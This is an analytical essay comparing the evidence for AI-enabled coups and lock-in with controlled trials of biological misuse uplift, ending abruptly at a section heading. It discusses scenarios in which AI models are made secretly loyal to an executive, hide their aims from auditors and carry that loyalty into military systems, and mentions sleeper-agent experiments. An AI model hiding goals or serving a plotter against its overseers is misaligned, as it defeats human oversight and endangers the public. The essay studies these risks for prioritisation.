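# Untested AI power-concentration scenarios and measured misuse uplift: how much the difference in evidence should count

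## The two risks and the objection from evidence

AI-enabled power concentration and AI misuse could both do enormous harm while the AI works as the people in charge of it wish. In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain political or military power that no one else can check. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. The main cases here are biological attacks and hacking by people outside the company that developed the AI. Both risks differ from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended.

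Even if engineers solved misalignment, so that AI reliably did what its controllers asked, a funder or government would still have to divide its effort between the two remaining dangers, misuse and power concentration. *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice profile from 80,000 Hours, ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. The introduction to *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, presents such coups as a risk that could be comparable in importance to misalignment.

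The doubt about this ranking arises because researchers can test more of the misuse risk than of the power-concentration risk on current AI systems. They can give a novice a chatbot and observe whether it helps with laboratory work, but they can't stage a coup to see whether AI makes it easier. The dispute is over how much this difference, called the evidence gap, should count.

Dividing effort between the two risks is difficult because work on one can worsen the other. 80,000 Hours points out that far fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities if a single actor held them all. Sharing AI widely narrows the gap in power but gives more people access to those capabilities. The organization leaves open whether concentration would, on balance, increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

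### Terms

Writers define power concentration differently. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require that AI enables a small group to acquire power, that the group uses it to disempower most people, and that the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The last condition is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse. An example would be a government run by AI systems that kept enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

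An AI-enabled coup is a narrower risk, in which a person or small group illegitimately seizes state power by using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. For example, a president might have the army's AI systems trained to obey the president personally, then cancel the next election. That would be a coup, but it would not meet 80,000 Hours' standard for extreme power concentration, because no single government makes all the important decisions in the world.

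The usual classifications separate power concentration from misuse, although a coup is also deliberate harm and could be counted as misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places power concentration among the systemic risks, which arise from the way AI enters economies and political systems.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they would have had. If 30 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a chatbot, and 20 in 100 complete it with textbooks and a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points. In practice, organizations use the term more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it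 to improvements from one model version to the next.

An uplift trial compares people given AI with a control group without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes the usual design, in which the control group keeps basic internet access. This makes the comparison realistic, but the control group may also use AI, because search engines now include it and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home. Researchers also disagree about what such trials are for. After volunteers went through a trial protocol, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis testing made no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do.

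A capability test measures what a model can do, without a human control group. Examples include asking a model virology questions and letting it try to break into a practice network. A high score doesn't show how much a person would gain from using the model.

A precursor is an observable event or ability that a scenario requires but that falls short of the feared outcome. For example, one scenario in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* depends on military AI that is secretly loyal to a company's chief executive. The paper cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The experiments are evidence about whether an AI can be secretly loyal, but no one has used such an AI to take over a country.

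### The objection in five steps

The argument depends on the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals.

1. Scenarios of AI-enabled coups and lock-in need a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Nobody has yet observed such an advantage.
3. Researchers can test biological and cyber uplift now, on existing models.
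4. A risk whose main premises remain untested deserves less weight.
5. So power concentration deserves less weight than its advocates give it.

This is a reconstruction. The steps turn up separately, in the work of different people, and some of those people would reject the conclusion.

Something close to premise 1 came up in an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in December 2025. The host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, said that the stories can begin to feel "a bit sci-fi" and asked whether they rest on extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion, a fast loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Her guest, Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, agreed that a company would need a very big intelligence explosion to secretly build a robot army and take over the world. But she said the president with the loyal army would not need one, because the coup would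 work just as well if several evenly matched companies were selling AI to the government.

Stead and Hobbs also treat decisive strategic advantage as one of several mechanisms, alongside mass surveillance, economic dependence and control over information. A defender of premise 1 could reply that a president whose army obeys no one else already has a decisive advantage over everybody at home. That reply saves the premise by changing its meaning, because the plotter's advantage now comes from controlling ordinary military systems rather than from a lead in AI over other developers.

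*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes closest to stating premise 2 outright when it observes that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities no one has yet demonstrated. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds a military reason for doubt. A system that could simulate a battle perfectly might find the route through prepared defenses with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Almost by definition, no one can predict what "wonder-weapons" that might decide a war immediately would look like. This argument is about war between states, and someone plotting a coup at home may face no prepared defenses. Advocates also concede part of the premise. Hadshar said that if AI stayed forever at its late-2025 level, she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration, only about the moderate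 kind already seen in history.

Few people dispute premise 3 as a statement about method, and developers and government institutes do run such tests.

Premise 4 is the hardest to find in print. Sienicki and Sienicki come near it when they argue that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole, and that each step needs its own argument. But they draw no conclusion about how much to discount a risk, and they decline to estimate probabilities. A blunter version appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give about AI risk. Four speakers in it hold that some harms are concrete and near-term while catastrophe from human-level AI is speculative or far away. Their concrete harms are lost jobs and rising inequality, however, not bioweapons. Seven speakers in the same study argue that concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control.

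Advocates have mostly replied to other objections. The 80,000 Hours profile lists five arguments against working on the problem: concentration might reduce other risks, the future might be all right anyway, efforts might backfire, power might stay distributed by default, and the problem might be too hard to solve. The fourth overlaps with premise 1 because it includes the possibility that no intelligence explosion happens. The list doesn't include the objection that the evidence is of the wrong kind. The strongest objection in Qureshi's summary of the podcast was that nearly everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration and so would resist it.

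### Three meanings of "less weight"

The conclusion can mean that power concentration is less probable than people who warn about it think, that it should get less effort, or that it should stay out of formal risk policies. People switch between these meanings, but an argument for one may not support the others.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5) and 18.0% for power centralization (12.1 to 24.8), and the intervals largely overlap. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimates fell to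 12% and 11%. When the experts picked their top three concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralization.

So these experts apply almost no discount for the evidence gap. However, the 18% covers more than coups, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a civilization-scale harm such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. An objector can also say that the survey only records the habit being criticized, which is giving an untested risk nearly the same number as a tested one.

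How much effort a risk deserves depends on its probability, how bad the outcome would be, how many people already work on it and how much an extra person could achieve. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration and, as of September 2025, of one public grant round, worth $4 million. Hadshar argued that because the field is so much smaller than the one working to prevent extinction from AI, the problem could be a hundredth as important and still be competitive as a use of someone's time. Her figure does not apply to misuse, because she was comparing power concentration with extinction, but the same reasoning does. Someone could accept that a coup is much less likely than a serious biological attack and still think the next researcher should work on coups.

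In a formal risk policy, an AI developer commits to test for listed dangers and to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Measurability has a practical importance here that it lacks elsewhere, because a threshold that no one can measure will never trigger a safeguard. A company might leave power concentration out of its policy for that reason alone, even if it thinks the risk is quite likely. Misuse does not fit the format perfectly either. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many existing thresholds refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the people in the baseline already have AI.

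### A testable risk may still be small

Premise 3 is only that researchers can test for uplift. The objection is persuasive partly because this is easily confused with the claim that they have tested for it and found a large danger. A trial can show no uplift, and even a clear positive result measures only one part of the risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models cyber risk using four factors, which are multiplied together in a simple version: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. An uplift trial mainly provides evidence about the probability of success. Suppose that ten people per decade each attempt an attack once, and that one attempt in a hundred would succeed without AI. Doubling the success rate then adds a tenth of a successful attack per decade. It adds nothing if nobody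 attempts the attack. If AI also leads a thousand more people to try, the trial will have missed most of the danger. In seven of the paper's nine scenarios, the modeled total risk is higher when attackers have the AI available at the time. These figures are tentative estimates rather than counts of attacks, and the researchers published them partly to invite criticism.

Biological attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that they are extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that skill alone seldom leads to an attack. It is less reassuring if AI gives the skill to the few people who have the intent but lack the training, and a trial with ordinary volunteers cannot show how many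 such people there are.

The same caution applies to power concentration. No one has tested a coup scenario from end to end, but the lack of a test is not evidence that the risk is large or that it is small.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are factual. Reading the scenarios closely and asking whether other routes to power exist would settle premise 1. The record of AI development and its military use bears on premise 2, and the trials and capability tests bear on premise 3. Premise 4 is a rule about how people ought to reason when evidence is missing, so no experiment on a model could confirm it. The rule also needs a separate defense for each meaning of "weight", because a reason to leave a risk out of a company's testing policy may not be a reason to think it improbable.

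## What the coup and lock-in scenarios assume

People who warn about AI-enabled coups reason from scenarios. They assume that AI can do certain things and that armies, governments or companies use it in certain ways, then work out what a small group could do. Because the argument is conditional, it can be sound even if the assumed AI never arrives, but estimating the probability of the outcome requires judging how likely the assumptions are.

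Most of the support for these scenarios comes from history and trends. Past coups show how few soldiers it can take to seize a capital, but they are relevant to an automated army only if whatever made them work would still be present. Growth in computing power suggests how many AI systems a company could run in a few years, if it continues. Adding detail to a scenario can mislead readers because it makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely, since each detail is one more thing that has to happen.

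Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out several of these scenarios. In one of them, the US government merges all leading AI development into a single project in 2030. The project's fictional director, Nathan Reeves, replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Soon the army's drones, tanks and communication networks are secretly loyal to him too. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

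The three authors offer the Reeves story as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes one dominant project, AI that can improve itself, a director whom nobody checks, a hidden loyalty that no outside tester finds, and an army that has given AI control of its weapons. Their other scenarios drop some of these conditions, so refuting the Reeves story would not rule out several of the others.

### How capable the AI has to be

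Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write in the Forethought report that AI would need "capabilities far beyond those we see today" to raise coup risk notably. They mean systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. They therefore already accept the objection that nobody had seen such AI. In April 2025 they cited many researchers and industry leaders who thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

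One estimate in the report gives a sense of the scale. By 2030, a single AI company might control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the computing power one company could afford in 2030. The published figures imply about 10²³ operations per second.
2. Divide by the computing power of a human brain, which the authors put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. This gives between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each thinking at human speed.
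3. Multiply by about five, because an AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year and an average American works about 1,800.

The estimated number of copies spans a factor of 10,000, entirely because of uncertainty about the brain. A diagram in the report shows only the top of the range, 1 to 10 billion copies. The computing power is extrapolated from current trends, and the whole estimate depends on the assumption that AI will do as much with each operation as a brain does. The estimate also counts workers rather than results. Ten million copies that need the same prototype would still have to wait for the factory to finish it.

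A company with a fixed supply of chips also has to choose between running more AI systems and running them faster. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never sleeps would do a month of human thinking in a day, but the company could run only a tenth as many systems as it could at human speed.

The two ends of the range support quite different claims. A study the authors cite finds that about 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development. The low estimate is a quarter of that number, and the high one is 2,500 times as large. The authors say such a workforce could put orders of magnitude more labor into military research, hacking and strategy than the entire world does now. At the low end, this is true only because those fields are a small part of all research and because the authors expect AI workers to be much more skilled than human ones. A domestic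 plotter may need far less labor, since replacing an army and a civil service is a smaller job than outdoing the whole world in research and strategy.

The scenarios also need cheap, capable robots, because copies of software cannot physically occupy a radio station. The report relies on a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production. It acknowledges that matching people at all physical tasks would take significant further progress.

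### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Even dictators depend on soldiers who might refuse an order, officials who might leak it, and workers who might strike. Forethought identifies three ways AI could free a leader from this dependence.

**Loyalty to institutional leaders.** An AI workforce could openly obey one person. The authors do not expect this by default, because they think there will be pressure to make military and government AI follow the law. They worry more about ambiguity and haste. In their military example, officials buy combat robots during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

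Current military AI already follows instructions and leaves human operators to ensure that its use is legal. The scenarios assume that it will still follow instructions after armies remove those operators. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is plainly meant to keep the army loyal to the law, but that it makes no provision for robots, so a line-by-line reading might not forbid a robot army loyal to the president.

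Most people would have reason to resist, and the 80,000 Hours profile adds that ordinary regulation might be enough to stop a leader from misusing a large AI workforce. But it argues that people can resist only if they can tell what is going on, and that secrecy, rapid change and AI advisers biased toward the companies that built them might keep people from knowing.

This answer works poorly for a president who demands loyal robots in public. Davidson gives a better one on AXRP, where he describes people objecting that the president could use the robots to stage a coup. The president wins anyway, having already made an example of earlier opponents. That is plausible, but it means AI completes a takeover that began by ordinary political means. Venezuela is a precedent for the political part. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

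An AI company's chief executive who planned a coup without legal authority over an army would have to hide the plan. They could order the company's researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually a military contractor would build weapons with one of these models. Experiments have produced models with hidden aims, and researchers have begun to test whether auditors can detect those aims. Nobody has passed a loyalty through several generations of models and into an army's equipment.

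Davidson described the obstacles on the AXRP podcast. Today's models are too erratic to keep such a secret well. A tester might invent a new method five years later and try it on a stored copy. Training records might survive, and a curious employee might look at them. The army would also use hundreds of specialized systems rather than one model. The secretly loyal AI would therefore have to help design all of them and keep every design controllable while military reviewers watched for foreign sabotage. Davidson said he did not know whether this was feasible and that it might be really hard.

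Fear of misalignment could also deter a plotter. 80,000 Hours lists this among its reasons why power might stay distributed, since a would-be ruler may not want to hand an army to an AI that could turn on them. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, argued that an executive with a comfortable life who was only 95% sure of the AI would be taking a 5% chance of helping it seize power for itself. Davidson replied that companies will probably accept some such risk whenever they release a powerful model, and that adding a secret loyalty may not increase it much. But he conceded, having not thought of it before, that a plotter would have to push the AI into the military faster than rivals pushed theirs, and that worry about misalignment would discourage this. The concession matters mainly if companies are cautious, which Davidson does not expect.

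**Exclusive access.** A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink because the cost of developing frontier models grows about 2.5-fold each year and governments may merge projects for security. Within a project, executives could restrict access on safety grounds, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations in April 2026. They could also replace the employees who would otherwise have access.

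The report's footnotes contain good evidence against concentration. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, so latecomers can often match a leading model within a year or two. In one database, four groups made the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty groups have made those built since. The authors mention this evidence but judge it weaker than the forces for concentration, which is hard to accept on these numbers alone.

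Their case depends instead on a break in the trend. They argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, an intelligence explosion would turn a short lead in time into a long lead in ability. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this might not happen, because the feedback could be weak or because abilities such as persuasion or AI research could have a low ceiling. It replies only that extreme concentration is far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning. Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimates a 40% chance that software improvements in the first four months after full automation would equal at least three years of progress at recent rates. A competitor four months behind would then be at least as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

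### How much force and how large a lead

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence could suppress all its competitors and form a "singleton", a single agency that makes the decisions at the top of the world order. He thought this depended heavily on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the front-runner would probably have no close competitor, but if that took decades, several projects would probably advance together.

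Bostrom's standard is global, and a coup in one country can fall well short of it. Forethought cites cases from Erica De Bruin's history of coups: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. On AXRP, Davidson used Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain the small numbers. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a plotter needs them to believe that everyone else has already given in, which is why plotters seize radio stations. A tenth of the army can win even if most soldiers privately support the old government, as long as those soldiers can't find out that the others do too.

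In Gabon, though, 150 men were enough only until a stronger force intervened. French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. All three countries also had weak institutions. The authors themselves say that mature democracies rarely face attempted military coups, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be.

Davidson applies the same arithmetic to an army of AI systems, arguing that 10% of them would be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But Singh's explanation is about frightened people who can't consult one another, and there is no reason to expect robots to hesitate for the same reasons. Whether the 90% stood aside would depend on what their designers told them to do, and telling them to do nothing would make a coup easy. Davidson also suggested on the AXRP podcast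 that one company's AI could control each robot while a rival company's AI could shut it down, which would make a coup much harder. The historical record provides little evidence about which of these armies anyone will build.

Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI, and they need very different leads:

- **Flawed command structure.** The army's systems obey the head of state even when the order is illegal. No lead over other AI developers is necessary. Davidson remarked that the strategy is obvious enough to need no brilliant AI adviser.
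- **Secret loyalties.** The company that supplies the AI can turn the army's systems against the government. The plotter must be better at hiding a loyalty than everyone else is at finding one.
- **Hacking.** The plotter seizes or disables many military systems at once. This takes a large lead in cyber offense, though perhaps only for the length of the attack.
- **Secret build-out.** Automated factories produce a private army before anyone reacts. The plotter needs something close to Bostrom's advantage, although against one government rather than the whole world. This is the only one of the four that doesn't require the state to have automated its own forces first.

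AI could also help someone take power by traditional means. A leader with much better AI than the opposition might find legal loopholes, target disinformation, or break into military communications to make it seem that a coup had already succeeded. Any advantage in AI would help somewhat, so this scenario has no sharp threshold for how large the lead must be.

Premise 1 of the objection, that these scenarios need a decisive strategic advantage, is therefore false for the president with loyal robots and close to true for the secret army.

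### Whether the defenders fall behind

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the best-developed case against a lasting lead. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even aging by 2029.

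Buterin considers what would happen if the defenders advanced too. Cleaner air might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles from spreading. In computer security, an attacker would find many flaws if only they had a superintelligent bug-finder, but software developers with similar tools could fix the flaws before release. Against superhuman persuasion, people could consult a somewhat weaker AI that was on their side. The defenses needn't be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

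Buterin sets three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. It must also not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts and that his arguments, like *AI 2027*, are speculative.

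Buterin was writing about an AI with its own goals, but his reasoning applies equally to a human who plots to outmatch everyone else. It counts against the hacking route, the secret army and any attempt at world domination. It hardly weakens the scenario of a president with a loyal army, because the president already has lawful control of physical security and so Buterin's first condition fails.

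In August 2025, Filan similarly asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop a coup. Davidson told AXRP that in the exclusive-access scenarios, the defenders' AI would be worse. In the loyal-robot scenarios, they might have excellent AI but be unable to install it on the government's machines, and it would have no legal authority to act. The point about the robots seems right. The point about exclusive access restates what Buterin disputes, so it needs support from Davidson's 40% estimate, or something like it. Buterin's "slightly less" capable defenders are badly outclassed if four months really can be worth three years, but otherwise they have a reasonable chance.

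The two sides' recommendations are closer than this suggests. Buterin agrees that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI to spread widely. Forethought recommends sharing strategic AI broadly and giving hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems.

### From one country to the world

A successful coup would leave most of the world outside the plotter's control, but Davidson thinks a coup in the leading AI country would make the rest of the world easier to dominate. If power in the United States stays divided, he said on AXRP, the country probably won't dominate everyone else even if it leads in AI. Some of its factions value trade and allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate prices and keep the proceeds. In this version, the coup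 comes before the decisive strategic advantage and helps create it, whereas in the objection the advantage comes first. The scenario still assumes that foreigners have nowhere else to buy comparable AI.

The 80,000 Hours profile describes another route, in which a country or company monopolizes advanced AI and outgrows everyone else until it holds more than 99% of the world's resources. Suppose it starts with a quarter of the world economy and grows 30% a year while the rest grows 3%. It would reach 99% in about 25 years. Even if it doubled every year, which no large economy has ever done, it would take about nine years. The monopoly would have to survive that long with every other government aware of what was happening. The profile calls such routes quite speculative and says that many complications make this one less likely.

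### What lock-in adds

Dictators die, their allies desert them, their subjects rebel and foreign armies invade. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that had to return power to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread that the country could not function without cooperation. Lock-in would require a regime to escape all of these pressures.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and the researcher Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can, would make it technically feasible to lock in an institution's values. The institution could store a detailed digital record of its founders' values, keep many copies in different places, and correct errors before they built up. AI systems that understood those values could run the institution and interpret the record in new situations.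 They could also check one another against the stored originals and restore any system that had drifted. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no human rival could dislodge it. The three concluded that it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mostly argued that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Computers already copy and repair data almost perfectly. But nobody knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend, let alone keep those goals fixed in circumstances the makers never imagined, so the argument assumes that misalignment has been solved. A regime that controls only its own country can still lose a war, so protection from foreign enemies requires global dominance, and the argument again depends on Bostrom's advantage.

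A weaker form of lock-in, in which a dictator stays in power at home, might not require a lead over other countries. 80,000 Hours points out that if AI did all the economic and military work, people would have no labor to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. Davidson suggested on AXRP that the ruler of a less powerful country might survive indefinitely by making a deal with a stronger one.

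Lock-in is also the main reason Davidson ranks coups above misuse. He told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are more important than AI-enabled bioterrorism or hacking, though he said he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth. He finds it easier to see a coup having permanent effects, because a bioweapon would rarely kill everyone. He also thought that many people want more power but very few want everyone dead. And he noted that developers are testing for biological uplift and will probably get evidence of it before they make such systems widely available, so he worries less about the biological risk partly because researchers can measure it.

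### The premises, one by one

The table labels a premise "observed" if it has happened or been demonstrated, "extrapolated" if it continues a present trend, and "assumed" if only argument supports it. Several premises have parts with different labels.

| Premise | Scenarios that need it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some elected leaders dismantle the checks on their power | Takeover by a head of state | Observed, as in Venezuela |
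| A small force can seize a state if others stand aside | All coups with military AI | Observed with human soldiers in weak states; assumed for automated armies and mature democracies |
| AI surpasses top experts in weapons research, strategy and hacking | Secret loyalties, hacking, secret build-out | Extrapolated |
| One company can run millions or billions of human-level workers by 2030 | Secret build-out, world domination | Computing power extrapolated; brain-like efficiency assumed |
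| Armies replace many soldiers with autonomous systems | Flawed command structure, secret loyalties, hacking | Extrapolated from military competition |
| Those systems put one person's orders above the law | Flawed command structure | Assumed; obedience to operators observed |
| A hidden loyalty survives several generations of AI and outside audits | Secret loyalties | Assumed; hidden aims in single models observed |
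| One project gets far ahead and stays there | Hacking, secret build-out, world domination | Rising costs extrapolated; runaway improvement assumed |
| Defenders cannot use their own AI to catch up | Hacking, secret build-out, world domination | Assumed |
| A national ruler can go on to dominate other countries | World domination, the strongest form of lock-in | Assumed |
| AI keeps pursuing a ruler's values for centuries or longer | Lock-in | Durable data storage observed; stable goals assumed |

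Several of the assumptions are about decisions people will make rather than what AI can do. Whether an army's robots would obey the president over the law depends on contracts, training documents and military doctrine, so no test of a chatbot could settle it.

Davidson has used premises like these to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He told AXRP it was 10% and called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work technically. If each of those two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, and the remaining uncertainties lower that to about 10%.

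While explaining this, Davidson wondered whether the number should be higher, because a president could also stage a coup and one might add the risks from the two routes. Adding them would overstate the total if both often happened in the same possible futures. Including a second route also protects the estimate against error less than it seems to, because neither route would work unless AI became far more capable than it was when he spoke.

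## Controlled trials of AI help with biology

The most careful trials of misuse uplift have been in biology. Researchers usually give participants a harmless task that resembles part of an attacker's work. AI has multiplied novices' scores on computer-based problems, but in the one large trial where novices had to do the work by hand, it made no detectable difference to how many finished.

### The Active Site trial

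Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Participants came for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

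The organizers supplied equipment and materials and gave participants a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. A group of 77 could use the internet and any AI model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organizers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using chatbots. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main outcome measure in advance.

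That result was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four.

The results for the separate tasks look better for AI. According to Active Site's summary, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and 18% produced the virus, against 12%. The internet group did better only at assembling DNA, by 18% to 16%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). But that comparison excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and with several tasks to compare, one low P value is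 not very surprising.

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early advantage can carry through. In their model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was still between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which they fitted after seeing how few people had finished, pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

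### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the main comparison depends on very few people. Each person in the AI group accounts for 1.3 percentage points of that group's rate. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have had the higher completion rate, but that result would also have been weak evidence.

The researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The actual success rates were much lower, which made an effect harder to detect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. If AI had tripled the odds, about 13 people would have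 finished, and the chance of detecting it would have been 73%.

The trial would have missed a real doubling of the success rate nearly two-thirds of the time. It is much better evidence against a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, well below the ratio of about six needed to reach the 40% success rate that the researchers planned for.

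The eight-week limit makes the result harder to interpret, because an attacker would have no such deadline. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the internet group, and more of its members were partway through the other tasks when the trial ended. With more time, some of them might have finished, or the internet group might have caught up.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

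The trial's implications for newer models depend on why the AI group did so poorly. If laboratory skill comes only with practice, better advice won't help novices much. But if the group failed because the advice was wrong, the problem may already be gone in newer models.

There is some evidence for the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual technique by watching it. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

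But the models also gave a lot of bad advice about assembling DNA. To find out how much this mattered, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND. Of the 60 people in the AI group who had requested materials for this task, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The manual work had looked like the main obstacle in the original analysis because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, but many people had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones.

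Choosing the pieces can be done entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written questions. The models' advice therefore seems to have caused a good part of the failure. Lack of manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Those 29 may also have been the more able participants, in which case the others would have fallen short of their 41% success rate even with the right plan.

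### Trials on a computer

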